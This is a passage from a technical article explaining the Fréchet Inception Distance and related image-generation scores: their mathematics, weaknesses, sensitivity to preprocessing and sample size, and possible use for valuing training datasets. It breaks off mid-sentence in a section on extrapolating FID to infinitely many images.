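# Fréchet Inception Distance and related scores for generated images, and their use as utility functions for training data

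## Scoring a set of generated images

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones, with a lower number meaning a closer match. FID dates from 2017, and *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) still calls it the "de facto arbiter" of image generation. It is the best known of the distributional scores, which summarise a whole set of generated images, usually by comparing it with a set of real ones. Because a generator learns from example images, a score for the generator can also be used to score the examples.

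### Why there is no correct answer to check

An image generator is a program that turns random numbers into pictures. The first of these scores came from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes a design in which one neural network turns a vector of random noise into an image, while a second network learns to tell such images from real ones. Training adjusts the first network until the second one makes mistakes. Diffusion models instead start from pure noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffusion models and the closely related flow models have become a dominant design. Many generators also accept an instruction, such as the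 class label "goldfish" or a sentence. In every case the aim is to produce new pictures that could have come from the same source as the training images.

That aim makes testing difficult. An image classifier can be tested by running it on photographs with known labels and counting the errors. But a request for a picture of a goldfish has millions of acceptable answers, and a good one need not match any existing photograph pixel for pixel.

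Statisticians traditionally evaluate a generative model by the probability, or likelihood, it assigns to real images it was not trained on. Barratt and Sharma (2018) point out in *A Note on the Inception Score* that GANs produce only samples and give no such probability. Even when the likelihood is available, it can be misleading. Borji (2021) notes in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* that a model can have a high likelihood and produce poor images, or a low likelihood and produce good ones.

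People can judge generated images by looking at them. Salimans and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to separate generated images from real ones. On handwritten digits from their best model, the workers were right 52.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the results varied with the design of the task and the workers' motivation, and they changed drastically once the workers got feedback on their mistakes and learned which flaws to look for. A deeper problem, which Borji also raises, is that looking at images is a poor way to judge their variety.

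Variety matters because a generator can fail without ever producing a bad picture. If it outputs the same flawless photograph of a goldfish every time, each picture looks real, but the generator is close to useless. GANs do fail in this way. Salimans and colleagues describe training runs in which the generator collapses until it "always emits the same point", and Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, describe a milder form, mode collapse, in which the generator produces a few prototype images instead of the variety found in the real data. So a generator needs both fidelity, meaning that its individual images look real, and diversity, meaning that its images as a set cover the variety of real ones.

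### Scores for one image and scores for a set

Many useful scores work on one or two images at a time. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) takes a pair of images and returns a distance between them. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* because pixel-by-pixel comparison is a poor match for human perception. For example, blurring a photograph changes its look a lot but its pixel values only a little. They collected 484,000 human judgements, most of them from people who saw a small patch of an image with two distorted copies and picked the closer copy, and used them to calibrate a distance between a neural network's internal features. LPIPS suits tasks with an original to compare against, such as sharpening a blurred photograph, but an image generated from random noise has no original.

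Aesthetic predictors can score a single image. The best-known one comes from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes it as a linear model that predicts the rating from 1 to 10 that people would give an image. Its input is a vector that CLIP, an OpenAI network, computes from the image. LAION used the predictor to sort billions of web images, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the roughly 600 million with a predicted rating of 5 or more. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers use the same predictor to judge generated images.

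Any per-image score can be averaged over a set of images to give a score for the generator that produced them. *Improved Training of Strong Stochastic Flow Maps* (2026) reports such averages for three predictors of human preference, alongside the FID of the same 50,000 images. Unlike FID, these averages do not penalise a lack of diversity, so a generator could maximise one by repeating the single image that scores highest. Passaro and colleagues observe a similar effect in practice, where training a generator towards higher per-image rewards can reduce the diversity of its output.

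The same problem arises when people filter data. Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor over two art collections and applied a threshold of 6.5, a common cut-off for "high-quality" images. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings in the WikiArt collection passed, and neither did any of the 30,011 images from the Greek and Roman department of the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Whether or not the individual scores are fair, the filter removes a whole kind of picture, and no single score reflects that loss. FID, by contrast, is a property of the whole set and not of any single image in it, as Dufour and colleagues stress.

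### Features and the Inception Score

Comparing sets of images requires a description of each image that is shorter than its pixels and closer to what the picture shows. This description usually comes from a neural network trained for another task. FID uses Inception-v3, an image classifier introduced in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015). The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them specific, such as breeds of dog or types of ship.

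A colour image enters Inception-v3 at 299 by 299 pixels, or about 268,000 numbers. Successive layers shrink the grid but describe each position with more numbers, ending with an 8-by-8 grid that has 2,048 numbers at each position. A pooling layer merges the 64 positions into a single list of 2,048 numbers, and a last layer converts that list into 1,000 probabilities, one per class. The 2,048 numbers are the image's features, and a fixed network used to compute them is called a feature extractor. The individual features don't have names such as "fur" or "water", but together they contain the information the classifier uses to distinguish the classes.

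The best early evidence that Inception features reflect how images look to people is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that distances between the internal features of trained networks agreed with human judgements of similarity far better than the classic pixel formulas did, and that untrained networks did much worse. They tested networks other than Inception on pairs of small image patches, so their result makes it plausible, but does not show, that Inception features are suitable for comparing sets of images.

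The first popular score to use this classifier was the Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues proposed in 2016. It needs only the final probabilities. Write $p(y|x_i)$ for the probabilities that the classifier gives to generated image $x_i$, and $p(y)$ for their average over all $N$ generated images. Then

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|x_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right)$$

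Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The score is high when the classifier gives one class a high probability for each image and different images fall into different classes. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from 1 to 1,000, and higher is better.

The formula does not use real images, so a generator with very little variety can score higher than real photographs. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and a generator alternates between one cat picture and one dog picture. If the classifier gives the correct class probability 1 each time, the average prediction is half and half, each divergence equals $\log 2$, and the score is 2, the maximum for two classes. Now suppose we score thousands of real photographs, half of cats and half of dogs,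 and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of only 90% because of odd angles and bad light. Each divergence is $0.9\log 1.8+0.1\log 0.2\approx 0.37$, and the score is about 1.44. Matching the real class proportions can also lower the score. If nine in ten real photographs show dogs, a generator that matches this proportion scores about 1.38 even when every image is perfectly clear.

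The Inception Score can also mislead on full-size image sets. Barratt and Sharma computed the score of 50,000 real ImageNet photographs and got about 64 with one standard version of Inception-v3. They then adjusted the pixels of GAN images to raise the classifier's confidence, class by class. This raised the score to 900 without making the images look more natural. Borji points out that a generator that memorises one photograph per ImageNet class would also score highly.

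Heusel and colleagues proposed FID because the Inception Score doesn't use real images. FID takes the 2,048 features from one layer earlier in the network and measures the distance between the generated and real sets using the features' means and covariances (the covariance records how much the features vary, and which of them vary together). The generator with two pictures now scores badly, because its features vary far less than those of real cats and dogs. Heusel and colleagues also damaged photographs of celebrities' faces with blur, noise, swirls and other distortions, at increasing strength. FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even fell. This was the inventors' own test, and faces are a hard case for a score built on ImageNet's classes, but the field adopted FID. The Inception Score is still used as a secondary measure. *Diffusion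 Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) uses it as one measure of fidelity and FID as the default for overall quality.

### The usual protocol on ImageNet

Most published FID figures for ImageNet come from the same routine:

1. Generate 50,000 images with the finished model.
2. Run each one through Inception-v3 and keep the 2,048 features from the last pooling layer.
3. Compute the mean and the covariance of these 50,000 feature vectors.
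4. Take the mean and covariance of the reference set, the real images that serve as the standard. For ImageNet this is the entire training set. Its statistics never change, so one file of them can serve everybody.
5. Put the two means and the two covariances into the FID formula.

The procedure has hardly changed since 2017, when Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with all the training images. Salimans and colleagues had already recommended 50,000 images for the Inception Score, reasoning that a measure of diversity needs a large sample. Dhariwal and Nichol set the current procedure for ImageNet by using the whole training set as the reference and evaluating every model with the same code. They did this because some earlier papers had used arbitrary subsets of the training images that other researchers could not easily obtain, and because small differences in software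 could change the score.

*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same reference files, and *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) follows the same protocol. When a model's developers have not published reference statistics, others have to recompute them. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) did this from 1,281,167 images in one case and from 25,000 in another, for a smaller collection of faces.

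Dhariwal and Nichol reached an FID of 4.59 on 256×256 ImageNet images in 2021. By 2025, the best FID in the comparison table of *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* was 1.13.

Even with 50,000 images, the FID of a class-conditional model depends on how the tester chooses a label for each image. The tester can draw labels at random or generate exactly 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. *AlphaFlow* (2025) reports that the second method lowers FID by up to 10% with no change to the model. *Improved Training of Strong Stochastic Flow Maps* uses exactly 50 per class, so its FID is not directly comparable with one from random labels.

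### From scoring models to scoring data

The comparisons so far are between models trained on the same data. FID can also compare datasets if the model design and training recipe are kept fixed. Suppose a generator trained on dataset A produces 50,000 images with an FID of 8, and the same procedure with dataset B gives an FID of 11. Dataset A then counts as the better dataset because lower FID is better, and the score with its sign reversed becomes the dataset's value, or utility.

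The score is calculated as before. In the ImageNet protocol, the training images are also the reference set. But when several training datasets are being compared, they cannot all be the reference, so someone has to choose real images that represent the goal.

People who choose or clean training images might want a score for a whole set of generated images, because a filter that rates training images one at a time doesn't show how removing every abstract painting would affect the trained model. People who pay for data might also want the score to help them divide money among the photographers and archives whose images were used to train the model.

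## How the Fréchet Inception Distance is defined and what it can miss

The FID formula needs only the mean and the covariance of each set of features. Write $\mu$ and $A$ for the mean and covariance of the real features, and $\nu$ and $B$ for those of the generated ones. In the form that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, the score is

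$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu-\nu\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}(A)+\mathrm{Tr}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\big(A^{1/2}BA^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The first term adds up the squared differences between $\mu$ and $\nu$, which are lists of 2,048 averages, one per feature. It is large when the generated images have, on average, too much or too little of what the features measure.

The other terms compare spread. Each covariance matrix has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the features, and the other entries measure how each pair of features varies together. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal, so $\mathrm{Tr}(A)$ is the total variance of the real features. The matrix square root $A^{1/2}$ is the matrix that gives $A$ when multiplied by itself. If the two covariances are equal, then $A^{1/2}BA^{1/2}=A^2$, the square root of that is $A$, and the spread terms sum to zero. Otherwise their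 sum is positive.

The remainder can be positive even when every feature has the right variance. For example, two features might have variance 1 in both sets but be uncorrelated in the real images and have a correlation of 0.8 in the generated ones. The generated features then have variance 1.8 along one diagonal direction and 0.2 along the other, and the spread terms come to $2+2-2(\sqrt{1.8}+\sqrt{0.2})\approx 0.42$. So FID also penalises a generator for getting the correlations between features wrong.

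Many papers, including the original one by Heusel and colleagues, write the last term as $\mathrm{Tr}((AB)^{1/2})$. The two versions give the same number.

### Moving one cloud of points onto another

The formula comes from a transport problem, in which the real features are points that must be moved until they are distributed like the generated features. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest possible average of the squared distances that the points travel. In this setting, the Wasserstein-2 distance is also called the Fréchet distance.

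Let $X$ be a real feature vector and $Y$ the place where the plan sends it. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2=\|\mu-\nu\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}(A)+\mathrm{Tr}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Tr}(C)$$

where $C$ is the covariance between starting points and destinations. Only $C$ depends on the plan, so the cheapest plan is the one with the largest $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$. For given $A$ and $B$ that trace cannot exceed $\mathrm{Tr}((A^{1/2}BA^{1/2})^{1/2})$, a result that *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (2023) traces to Dowson and Landau and to Gelbrich. When both clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), some plan reaches the limit. Lee and Kim (2026) write it out in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*: shift the centre of the cloud from $\mu$ to $\nu$, then stretch or squeeze the cloud around its new centre. For Gaussian features, FID is therefore exactly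 the average squared distance travelled under the cheapest plan.

Real features aren't Gaussian, so the formula gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the features. Gelbrich proved that this value is never larger than the true squared distance between the feature distributions, as *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020) explains. The two are equal for Gaussians and, according to *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), for a somewhat wider family of distributions with elliptical contours. Therefore, apart from the error in estimating means and covariances from a finite sample, a high FID proves that the two sets of features differ, but a low FID does not prove that they match.

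Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are the same only if they agree on the average of every function in a sufficiently rich family, such as all polynomials of the features. They knowingly kept only the first two orders, mean and covariance, "for practical reasons". They then chose the Gaussian for convenience, not because they had found that Inception features follow one. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, which roughly means that it adds the fewest further assumptions.

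Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption that Inception features are Gaussian in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*. If feature vectors are Gaussian, their projection onto any line is Gaussian too. The study projected the features of several image collections onto 1,000 random lines and ran a standard normality test on each projection. The average p-value was about $10^{-58}$ for ImageNet and $10^{-20}$ for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. These p-values rule out an exact Gaussian but don't show how far from Gaussian the features are, because with a large sample the test rejects normality even when the departure is small. One likely reason for the poor fit is that ImageNet contains many classes. *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) argues that the features of such a dataset form several clusters, which a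 single Gaussian describes poorly.

### One feature at a time

With a single feature, the covariances are ordinary variances, $\sigma^2$ for the real images and $\tau^2$ for the generated ones. The spread terms become $\sigma^2+\tau^2-2\sigma\tau$, and the whole formula shrinks to

$$(\mu-\nu)^2+(\sigma-\tau)^2$$

*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) notes that one-dimensional Gaussians can be treated as points on a plane, with the mean on one axis and the standard deviation on the other, and that the Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians is the straight-line distance between their points. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

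Suppose the real feature follows $N(0,1)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A generator that produces $N(0.5,1)$ has the right variety, but its values are too high by 0.5, so it scores $0.5^2+0^2=0.25$. A generator that produces $N(0,0.5^2)$ has the right mean but only half the spread, and it also scores $0^2+0.5^2=0.25$. A third generator with too much spread, $N(0,1.5^2)$, gets 0.25 as well. Every Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation lie on a circle of radius 0.5 around $(0,1)$ gets this score, so the score alone can't distinguish a shifted mean from a change in spread.

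*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) points out that the full FID formula gives the same value when the real and generated sets are swapped, so the score cannot indicate whether the generated images vary too little or too much.

Lee and Kim found all of these errors in a single FID score of the kind papers report. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, using 50 denoising steps, and compared them with COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. The FID was 14.6, which they split over 2,048 perpendicular directions in feature space. One direction accounted for 24% of the total, and along it the average of the generated images had shifted away from COCO's cluttered scenes towards simple pictures of one subject. Along another direction, related to brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings, the averages matched but the generated images had only 0.56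 times the variance of the real ones. Along a direction related to food, they had 1.16 times the variance. These labels are approximate because Lee and Kim got them by imperfectly matching each direction to a list of concepts, but the distinction between a shift in the average and a change in variance doesn't depend on the labels.

When Lee and Kim raised the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50, the images scored better on ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, but FID got worse. The same split helps explain this, since two thirds of the increase in FID lay along the simple-composition direction. The extra steps had moved the pictures further from COCO's typical layout, which raises FID even if people don't mind the difference.

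### Same mean and covariance, different pictures

If the generator produces only $-1$ and $+1$, with equal probability, its outputs have mean 0 and variance 1, exactly as for $N(0,1)$, so it scores 0, the same as a perfect copy of $N(0,1)$. The true squared Wasserstein-2 distance is $2-2\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.40$. This is the average squared distance that values move under the optimal transport plan, which sends every positive value to $+1$ and every negative value to $-1$.

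Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) give a two-feature example in the *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID*. The reference is a round Gaussian cloud, and the other distribution is a mixture of four smaller clouds to its right, left, top and bottom. As the four clouds move outwards, they shrink, which keeps the overall mean and covariance fixed. *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024) describes how the mixture looks less and less like the reference while the Fréchet distance stays at zero.

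Chen proves that this can happen with any reference distribution whose features vary at all and have finite variance, because a different distribution with the same mean and covariance always exists. The proof uses the Gaussian with that mean and covariance if the reference isn't Gaussian, and a suitable non-Gaussian distribution if it is.

Chen looked for actual pictures that show this flaw in FID, because the mathematical possibility doesn't prove that any exist. Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and adjusted the pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of ImageNet photographs. The finished images still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 of 512 real ImageNet photographs that were not in the reference. The real photographs scored this badly only because 512 images are far too few for a good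 estimate. A larger sample doesn't remove the problem. Chen also built an artificial set of feature vectors that fall into two clusters but match the mean and covariance of real features from CIFAR, a collection of tiny photographs. With 25,000 vectors, the artificial set scored 2.00, almost the same as the 1.99 of a second batch of real features.

This is probably not a serious concern when scoring an ordinary generator. A mean and a covariance of this size contain about 2.1 million separate numbers, and a generator that was never trained on them is unlikely to match them all while producing badly wrong pictures. The concern is greater when developers train on the score itself, as some now do. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports an FID of 0.77 for a generator after further training to reduce the Fréchet distance between Inception features. Real photographs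 from ImageNet's validation set, which are not part of the reference, have an FID of 1.68. The generator's lower score is not a good reason to conclude that its pictures are more realistic than photographs.

### A number without a unit

FID is a squared distance in feature space, and Inception's features have no unit. Multiplying all the features by 10 would preserve their information about every image but make each FID 100 times as large. Chen and colleagues note that FID "is not scale invariant", so they have to fix a scale before they can say how accurate an estimate of it is.

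The scale of the Fréchet distance depends on the network used to compute it. *AdvFD* (2026) lists the distance between ImageNet's validation photographs and its reference statistics under six networks, including 1.68 with Inception, 56.87 with ConvNeXt and 0.04 with MAE. To average over such different scales, *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) divides each distance by the value for real validation images. A result of 1 then means that the generated images are as far from the reference as the real validation images are. This gives the distances a common baseline, but it doesn't measure how much better images look at 1 than at 2.

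FID is a squared distance, so in the one-feature example a generator that is off by 1 instead of 0.5 has twice the error but four times the score. This is awkward when a change in FID is used to measure value. Suppose one archive's photographs lower a generator's FID from 11 to 8, and another archive's lower a different generator's FID from 5 to 2. Both contributions are 3 points of FID, but in plain distance, the square root of FID, the first is 0.49 and the second is 0.82. FID and its square root rank generators in the same order, so the ordinary use of FID gives no reason to base payments on one rather than the other.

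### The original evidence

The case for FID in 2017 rested mostly on the experiment with damaged portraits. Heusel and colleagues computed the reference mean and covariance from all of CelebA, drew 50,000 of the same portraits at random, and damaged them at three increasing strengths. There were six kinds of damage:

- random noise, blended into the picture at 25%, 50% or 75%
- blur
- five black rectangles at random positions
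- a swirl that twists part of the picture
- "salt and pepper", which turns 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels black or white
- contamination, which replaces 25%, 50% or 75% of the portraits with ImageNet pictures

FID's steady rise with the damage is good evidence that more of the same damage gives a worse score, which is a modest claim. The contamination test is perhaps the most interesting of the six, because each picture in the mixture is a good photograph and only the set as a whole is wrong.

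Heusel and colleagues concluded that FID is consistent with human judgement, but nobody rated any images in this experiment. They assumed that a more heavily damaged portrait looks worse, which is surely true for damage this crude. The experiment gives little evidence about how well FID compares two good generators whose flaws are hard to see. They also didn't check whether FID ranks different kinds of damage as people would, for example whether a slight blur that viewers hardly notice raises FID less than a black rectangle across the face. None of the six tests reduced variety, say by removing all the portraits of older people, although mode collapse was one of the failures that the paper set out to avoid. The samples they printed from generators with FIDs between 500 and 3 do get better as FID falls, but these are only illustrations. By the following year, *An Improved Evaluation Framework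 for Generative Adversarial Networks* had reported cases, on datasets with several classes, where FID disagreed with human judgement.

### Resizing and compression

Inception needs images of 299 by 299 pixels, so most images need resizing before scoring. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) showed in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that resizing can change FID by more than the difference between competing generators.

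When a picture shrinks from 1,024 to 299 pixels across, each new pixel replaces about twelve old ones. A well-designed program takes a weighted average of all of them, so it averages over a wider area when the picture shrinks more. The standard PyTorch and TensorFlow programs for FID averaged over a small fixed area instead and skipped many of the old pixels. This caused aliasing, which shows up as jagged edges and noisy hair.

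Parmar and colleagues measured the effect on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, and on faces generated by StyleGAN2, a GAN. Their baseline was the bicubic method in the Python image library PIL, which averages properly. The first column of scores in the table compares real faces shrunk by each method with the same faces shrunk by the baseline method. The second compares StyleGAN2's faces, shrunk by each method, with real faces shrunk by the baseline method. The last compares StyleGAN2's faces with real faces when both are shrunk by the same method.

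| Shrinking method | Real faces against themselves | StyleGAN2, baseline method for real faces | StyleGAN2, same method for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic (baseline) | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

When two copies of the same real photographs are processed with different methods, the distance between them can be 4.36, which is larger than the 2.98 between StyleGAN2's images and real photographs. This mismatch in methods can easily happen in practice, when one group publishes reference statistics and another scores its own images with different software. Using the same method for real and generated images removes most of the problem, but cruder methods still give slightly lower scores, presumably because they discard details that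 the generator got wrong.

File formats have a similar effect. JPEG compression discards information that people barely notice. Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel images of real faces as JPEGs at quality 75, PIL's default, and compared them with lossless copies. The two sets look identical, but the FID between them was about 21. The FIDs of recent generators for these faces typically differed by less than 1.

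Compressing generated images can also improve their FID. The LSUN church photographs are JPEG files, and StyleGAN2 learned to reproduce the churches better than the compression artifacts. Its images had an FID of 4.00 when Parmar and colleagues saved them losslessly, and the same images had an FID of 3.48 after JPEG compression at quality 87.

The most relevant test for scoring training data is one that changed the training images themselves. Parmar and colleagues shrank FFHQ to 256 pixels by four methods and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version, measuring the results against real faces prepared in the same way. The three careless methods led to average FIDs between 4.82 and 5.13, while the careful one led to 6.21, so the best-prepared data got the worst score. Repeated runs differed by about 0.1 to 0.2. They suspect that sharper, more faithful images are harder to imitate because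 they contain more detail. If FID were used to measure a dataset's value here, it would rank the carelessly resized versions above the careful one.

Parmar and colleagues recommend shrinking images with a method that averages properly and storing training images in the lossless PNG format. They also released a program, Clean-FID, that resizes images consistently. They found that the choice of resizing method can change which model, or which stage of training, scores best. The worst aliasing occurs only when images are shrunk, so the common 256-pixel ImageNet benchmark avoids it, because its images are enlarged slightly to 299 pixels.

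Pipelines also differ in which version of Inception they use and how they choose class labels. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) scores one of its two ImageNet models with a TensorFlow version of Inception and the other with Nvidia's PyTorch version. This is fine for comparing settings of the same model, which is the paper's purpose, but less suitable for comparing the two models. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) reports that generating exactly 50 images per class lowers FID by about 0.1, and notes that many earlier papers don't explain how they chose their labels. Leading scores are between 1 and 2, so a gap of 0.1 between two papers may come entirely from this choice. The safe course is to recompute both scores from the images with the same program and the same reference.

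Someone who values datasets would normally put all the generators through the same evaluation, but the contributors' own files can still differ. If one photographer delivers lossless originals and another delivers JPEGs, the generators may learn different traces of compression, and part of the difference in their scores could come from how the files were saved.

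## How the number of images changes the score

A generator's true FID is the score it would get with an unlimited number of images. Published scores come from a finite sample, usually 50,000 images, and are too high on average. Testers usually compute the sample's mean and covariance and put them into the FID formula as if they were exact, which gives a plug-in estimate. The estimate's bias is the difference between its average value and the true FID.

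The bias is easy to see when both sets contain real photographs from the same source. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) compared the training and test photographs of CIFAR-10. The true distance should be about zero, but with 10,000 images FID was about 8.1 and still falling as the sample grew. FID is never negative, so random errors can't cancel out. The score goes up whether a sample happens to have slightly too much or too little of some feature.

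### Chance correlations

A simple case shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that the real and generated images have $d$ independent features, each following $N(0,1)$. Both covariance matrices are then the identity matrix $I$, and the true FID is 0. The tester knows the real images' mean and covariance exactly and estimates only the generator's, from $n$ images.

Sampling error in the mean adds little to the score. The average of $n$ values with variance 1 has variance $1/n$, so each feature adds $1/n$ to the expected score, and the $d$ features together add $d/n$.

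For the covariance, write the sample covariance as $I+H$, where $H$ contains the errors. Take the $d$ perpendicular directions along which the sample features are uncorrelated. Along each one the sample has a variance of $1+h$ instead of 1, which adds $(\sqrt{1+h}-1)^2$ to the score, or about $h^2/4$ when $h$ is small. The sum of $h^2$ over these directions equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of $H$. On average, the square of a diagonal entry is $2/n$ and the square of any other entry is $1/n$. With $d$ diagonal entries and $d(d-1)$ others, the expected contribution of the covariance is

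$$\frac14\left(\frac{2d}{n}+\frac{d(d-1)}{n}\right)=\frac{d^2+d}{4n}$$

With 50,000 images and Inception's 2,048 features, the covariance term adds 20.98 to the FID and the mean term adds 0.04. A perfect generator would therefore get an FID of about 21.

Nearly all of this comes from chance correlations between features. The 2,048 features form about 2.1 million pairs, and in a sample of 50,000 images two unrelated features typically show a correlation of about 0.004 by chance. The formula penalises these correlations in the same way as real ones. Each adds only 0.00001 to the score, but there are about 2.1 million of them.

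Real Inception features have smaller variances than 1, so actual figures are lower. A formula from Chen and colleagues shows how much this matters. If the generator matches the reference and the features have variances $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ along two of the perpendicular directions, that pair of directions adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}$$

This is $1/(2n)$ when both variances are 1, and it is never more than the smaller variance divided by $n$. A direction with almost no variance therefore adds almost nothing to the bias, whichever direction it is paired with. For the ImageNet generators that Chen and colleagues tested, the bias at 50,000 images was about 0.6.

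A finite reference set also adds bias. In the identity example, estimating the reference covariance from $m$ photographs adds another $(d^2+d)/(4m)$. ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would add only 0.8, but a reference set of 25,000 would add 42. Generating more images doesn't reduce this bias, which is a problem for anyone who assembles a small reference set for a particular purpose.

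### Why equal numbers are not always fair

Chong and Forsyth (2019) argue in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that the bias differs between generators, so scoring them all with the same number of images doesn't make the comparison fair. If the bias were the same for every generator, it wouldn't affect the rankings.

Their argument treats the score as a smooth function $G$ of averages over the generated images. With a single average, let $I$ be its true value and $I+\xi$ the value in a sample of $N$ images. The error $\xi$ is zero on average and has variance $C/N$, where $C$ measures how much the quantity varies from image to image. Expanding $G$ around $I$ gives

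$$\mathbb{E}[G(I+\xi)]\approx G(I)+\frac{G''(I)}{2}\cdot\frac{C}{N}$$

The part of the error proportional to $\xi$ averages to zero, but the part caused by the curvature of $G$ remains. Its size depends on $C$ and $I$, which both depend on the generator.

Bińkowski and colleagues had already shown that this can reverse a ranking, even with one feature. If the reference is $N(0,1)$, an exact copy of it has a true FID of 0, and a generator whose standard deviation is 0.9 has a true FID of 0.01. But with ten samples from each, the formula in the paper gives an average estimate of 0.155 for the exact copy and 0.140 for the narrower generator. The narrower generator's samples vary less, so its estimated mean and standard deviation have smaller random errors, which outweighs its higher true FID. With more features too, scaling down a generator's covariance shrinks every term of the bias, so small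 samples tend to favour generators with too little variety.

Another example uses 2,048 features. Their values are drawn from Gaussians, with negative values replaced by zero because Inception's features are never negative. One of the two competing distributions differs from the reference mostly in its means, and the other mostly in its covariances.

| | Wrong means | Wrong covariances |
|---|---|---|
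| True FID | 1123.0 | 1114.8 |
| Average estimate from 50,000 samples | 1133.7 | 1136.2 |
| Average estimate from 100,000 samples | 1128.0 | 1126.4 |

The distribution with the wrong covariances is closer to the reference, but it got the worse score in all 100 trials with 50,000 samples. With 100,000 samples, the order was right in all 100. The estimates at 50,000 had standard deviations of only 0.2 and 0.5, so someone who repeated the test would get almost the same scores each time and might well trust the wrong ranking. The example is somewhat contrived, since these distances are far larger than those of a working generator and the true values differ by less than 1%. It shows that the score can consistently rank two distributions wrongly at the usual sample size, but it doesn't show that this is common.

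Chong and Forsyth trained two copies of DCGAN, an early GAN design, on celebrity faces and found that which copy had the better FID depended on $N$, the number of images used to compute it. They concluded that "No comparison that uses FID$_N$ is reliable."

That conclusion looks too strong given newer figures. Chen and colleagues measured the error of the plug-in estimate for seven ImageNet generators, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models (which build a picture piece by piece). With 50,000 images, the error averaged 0.63 and its standard deviation across the generators was only 0.03. With 10,000 images, the average was 3.59 and the standard deviation 0.13. Most of the bias was therefore common to all seven and would cancel in a comparison at equal sample sizes. A gap of 0.1 between two of these generators would probably be meaningful with 50,000 images but mean very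 little with 10,000. Unequal sample sizes are a much bigger problem, because scoring one generator with 10,000 images and another with 50,000 would put the first at a disadvantage of about 3 points.

These seven generators all imitate ImageNet well, so their covariances are presumably similar. The covariances of generators trained on different datasets may differ more. If one archive contains only studio portraits and another contains many kinds of photograph, a generator trained on the first will probably produce less varied images and have a smaller bias in its score. Scoring each generator with only a few thousand images to save time would then unfairly favor the portrait archive.

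### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no estimate of FID is unbiased for every generator. Suppose a generator draws each image from one distribution with probability $\alpha$ and from another with probability $1-\alpha$. The average value of any estimate based on $n$ images is then a polynomial in $\alpha$. But the true FID involves the standard deviation of the mixture, which is the square root of a quadratic in $\alpha$ and not a polynomial. The two can't agree for every $\alpha$, so a correction can shrink the bias but not remove it in all cases.

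Chong and Forsyth's correction, FID∞, uses the regular way in which the bias shrinks. The average plug-in estimate from $n$ images is

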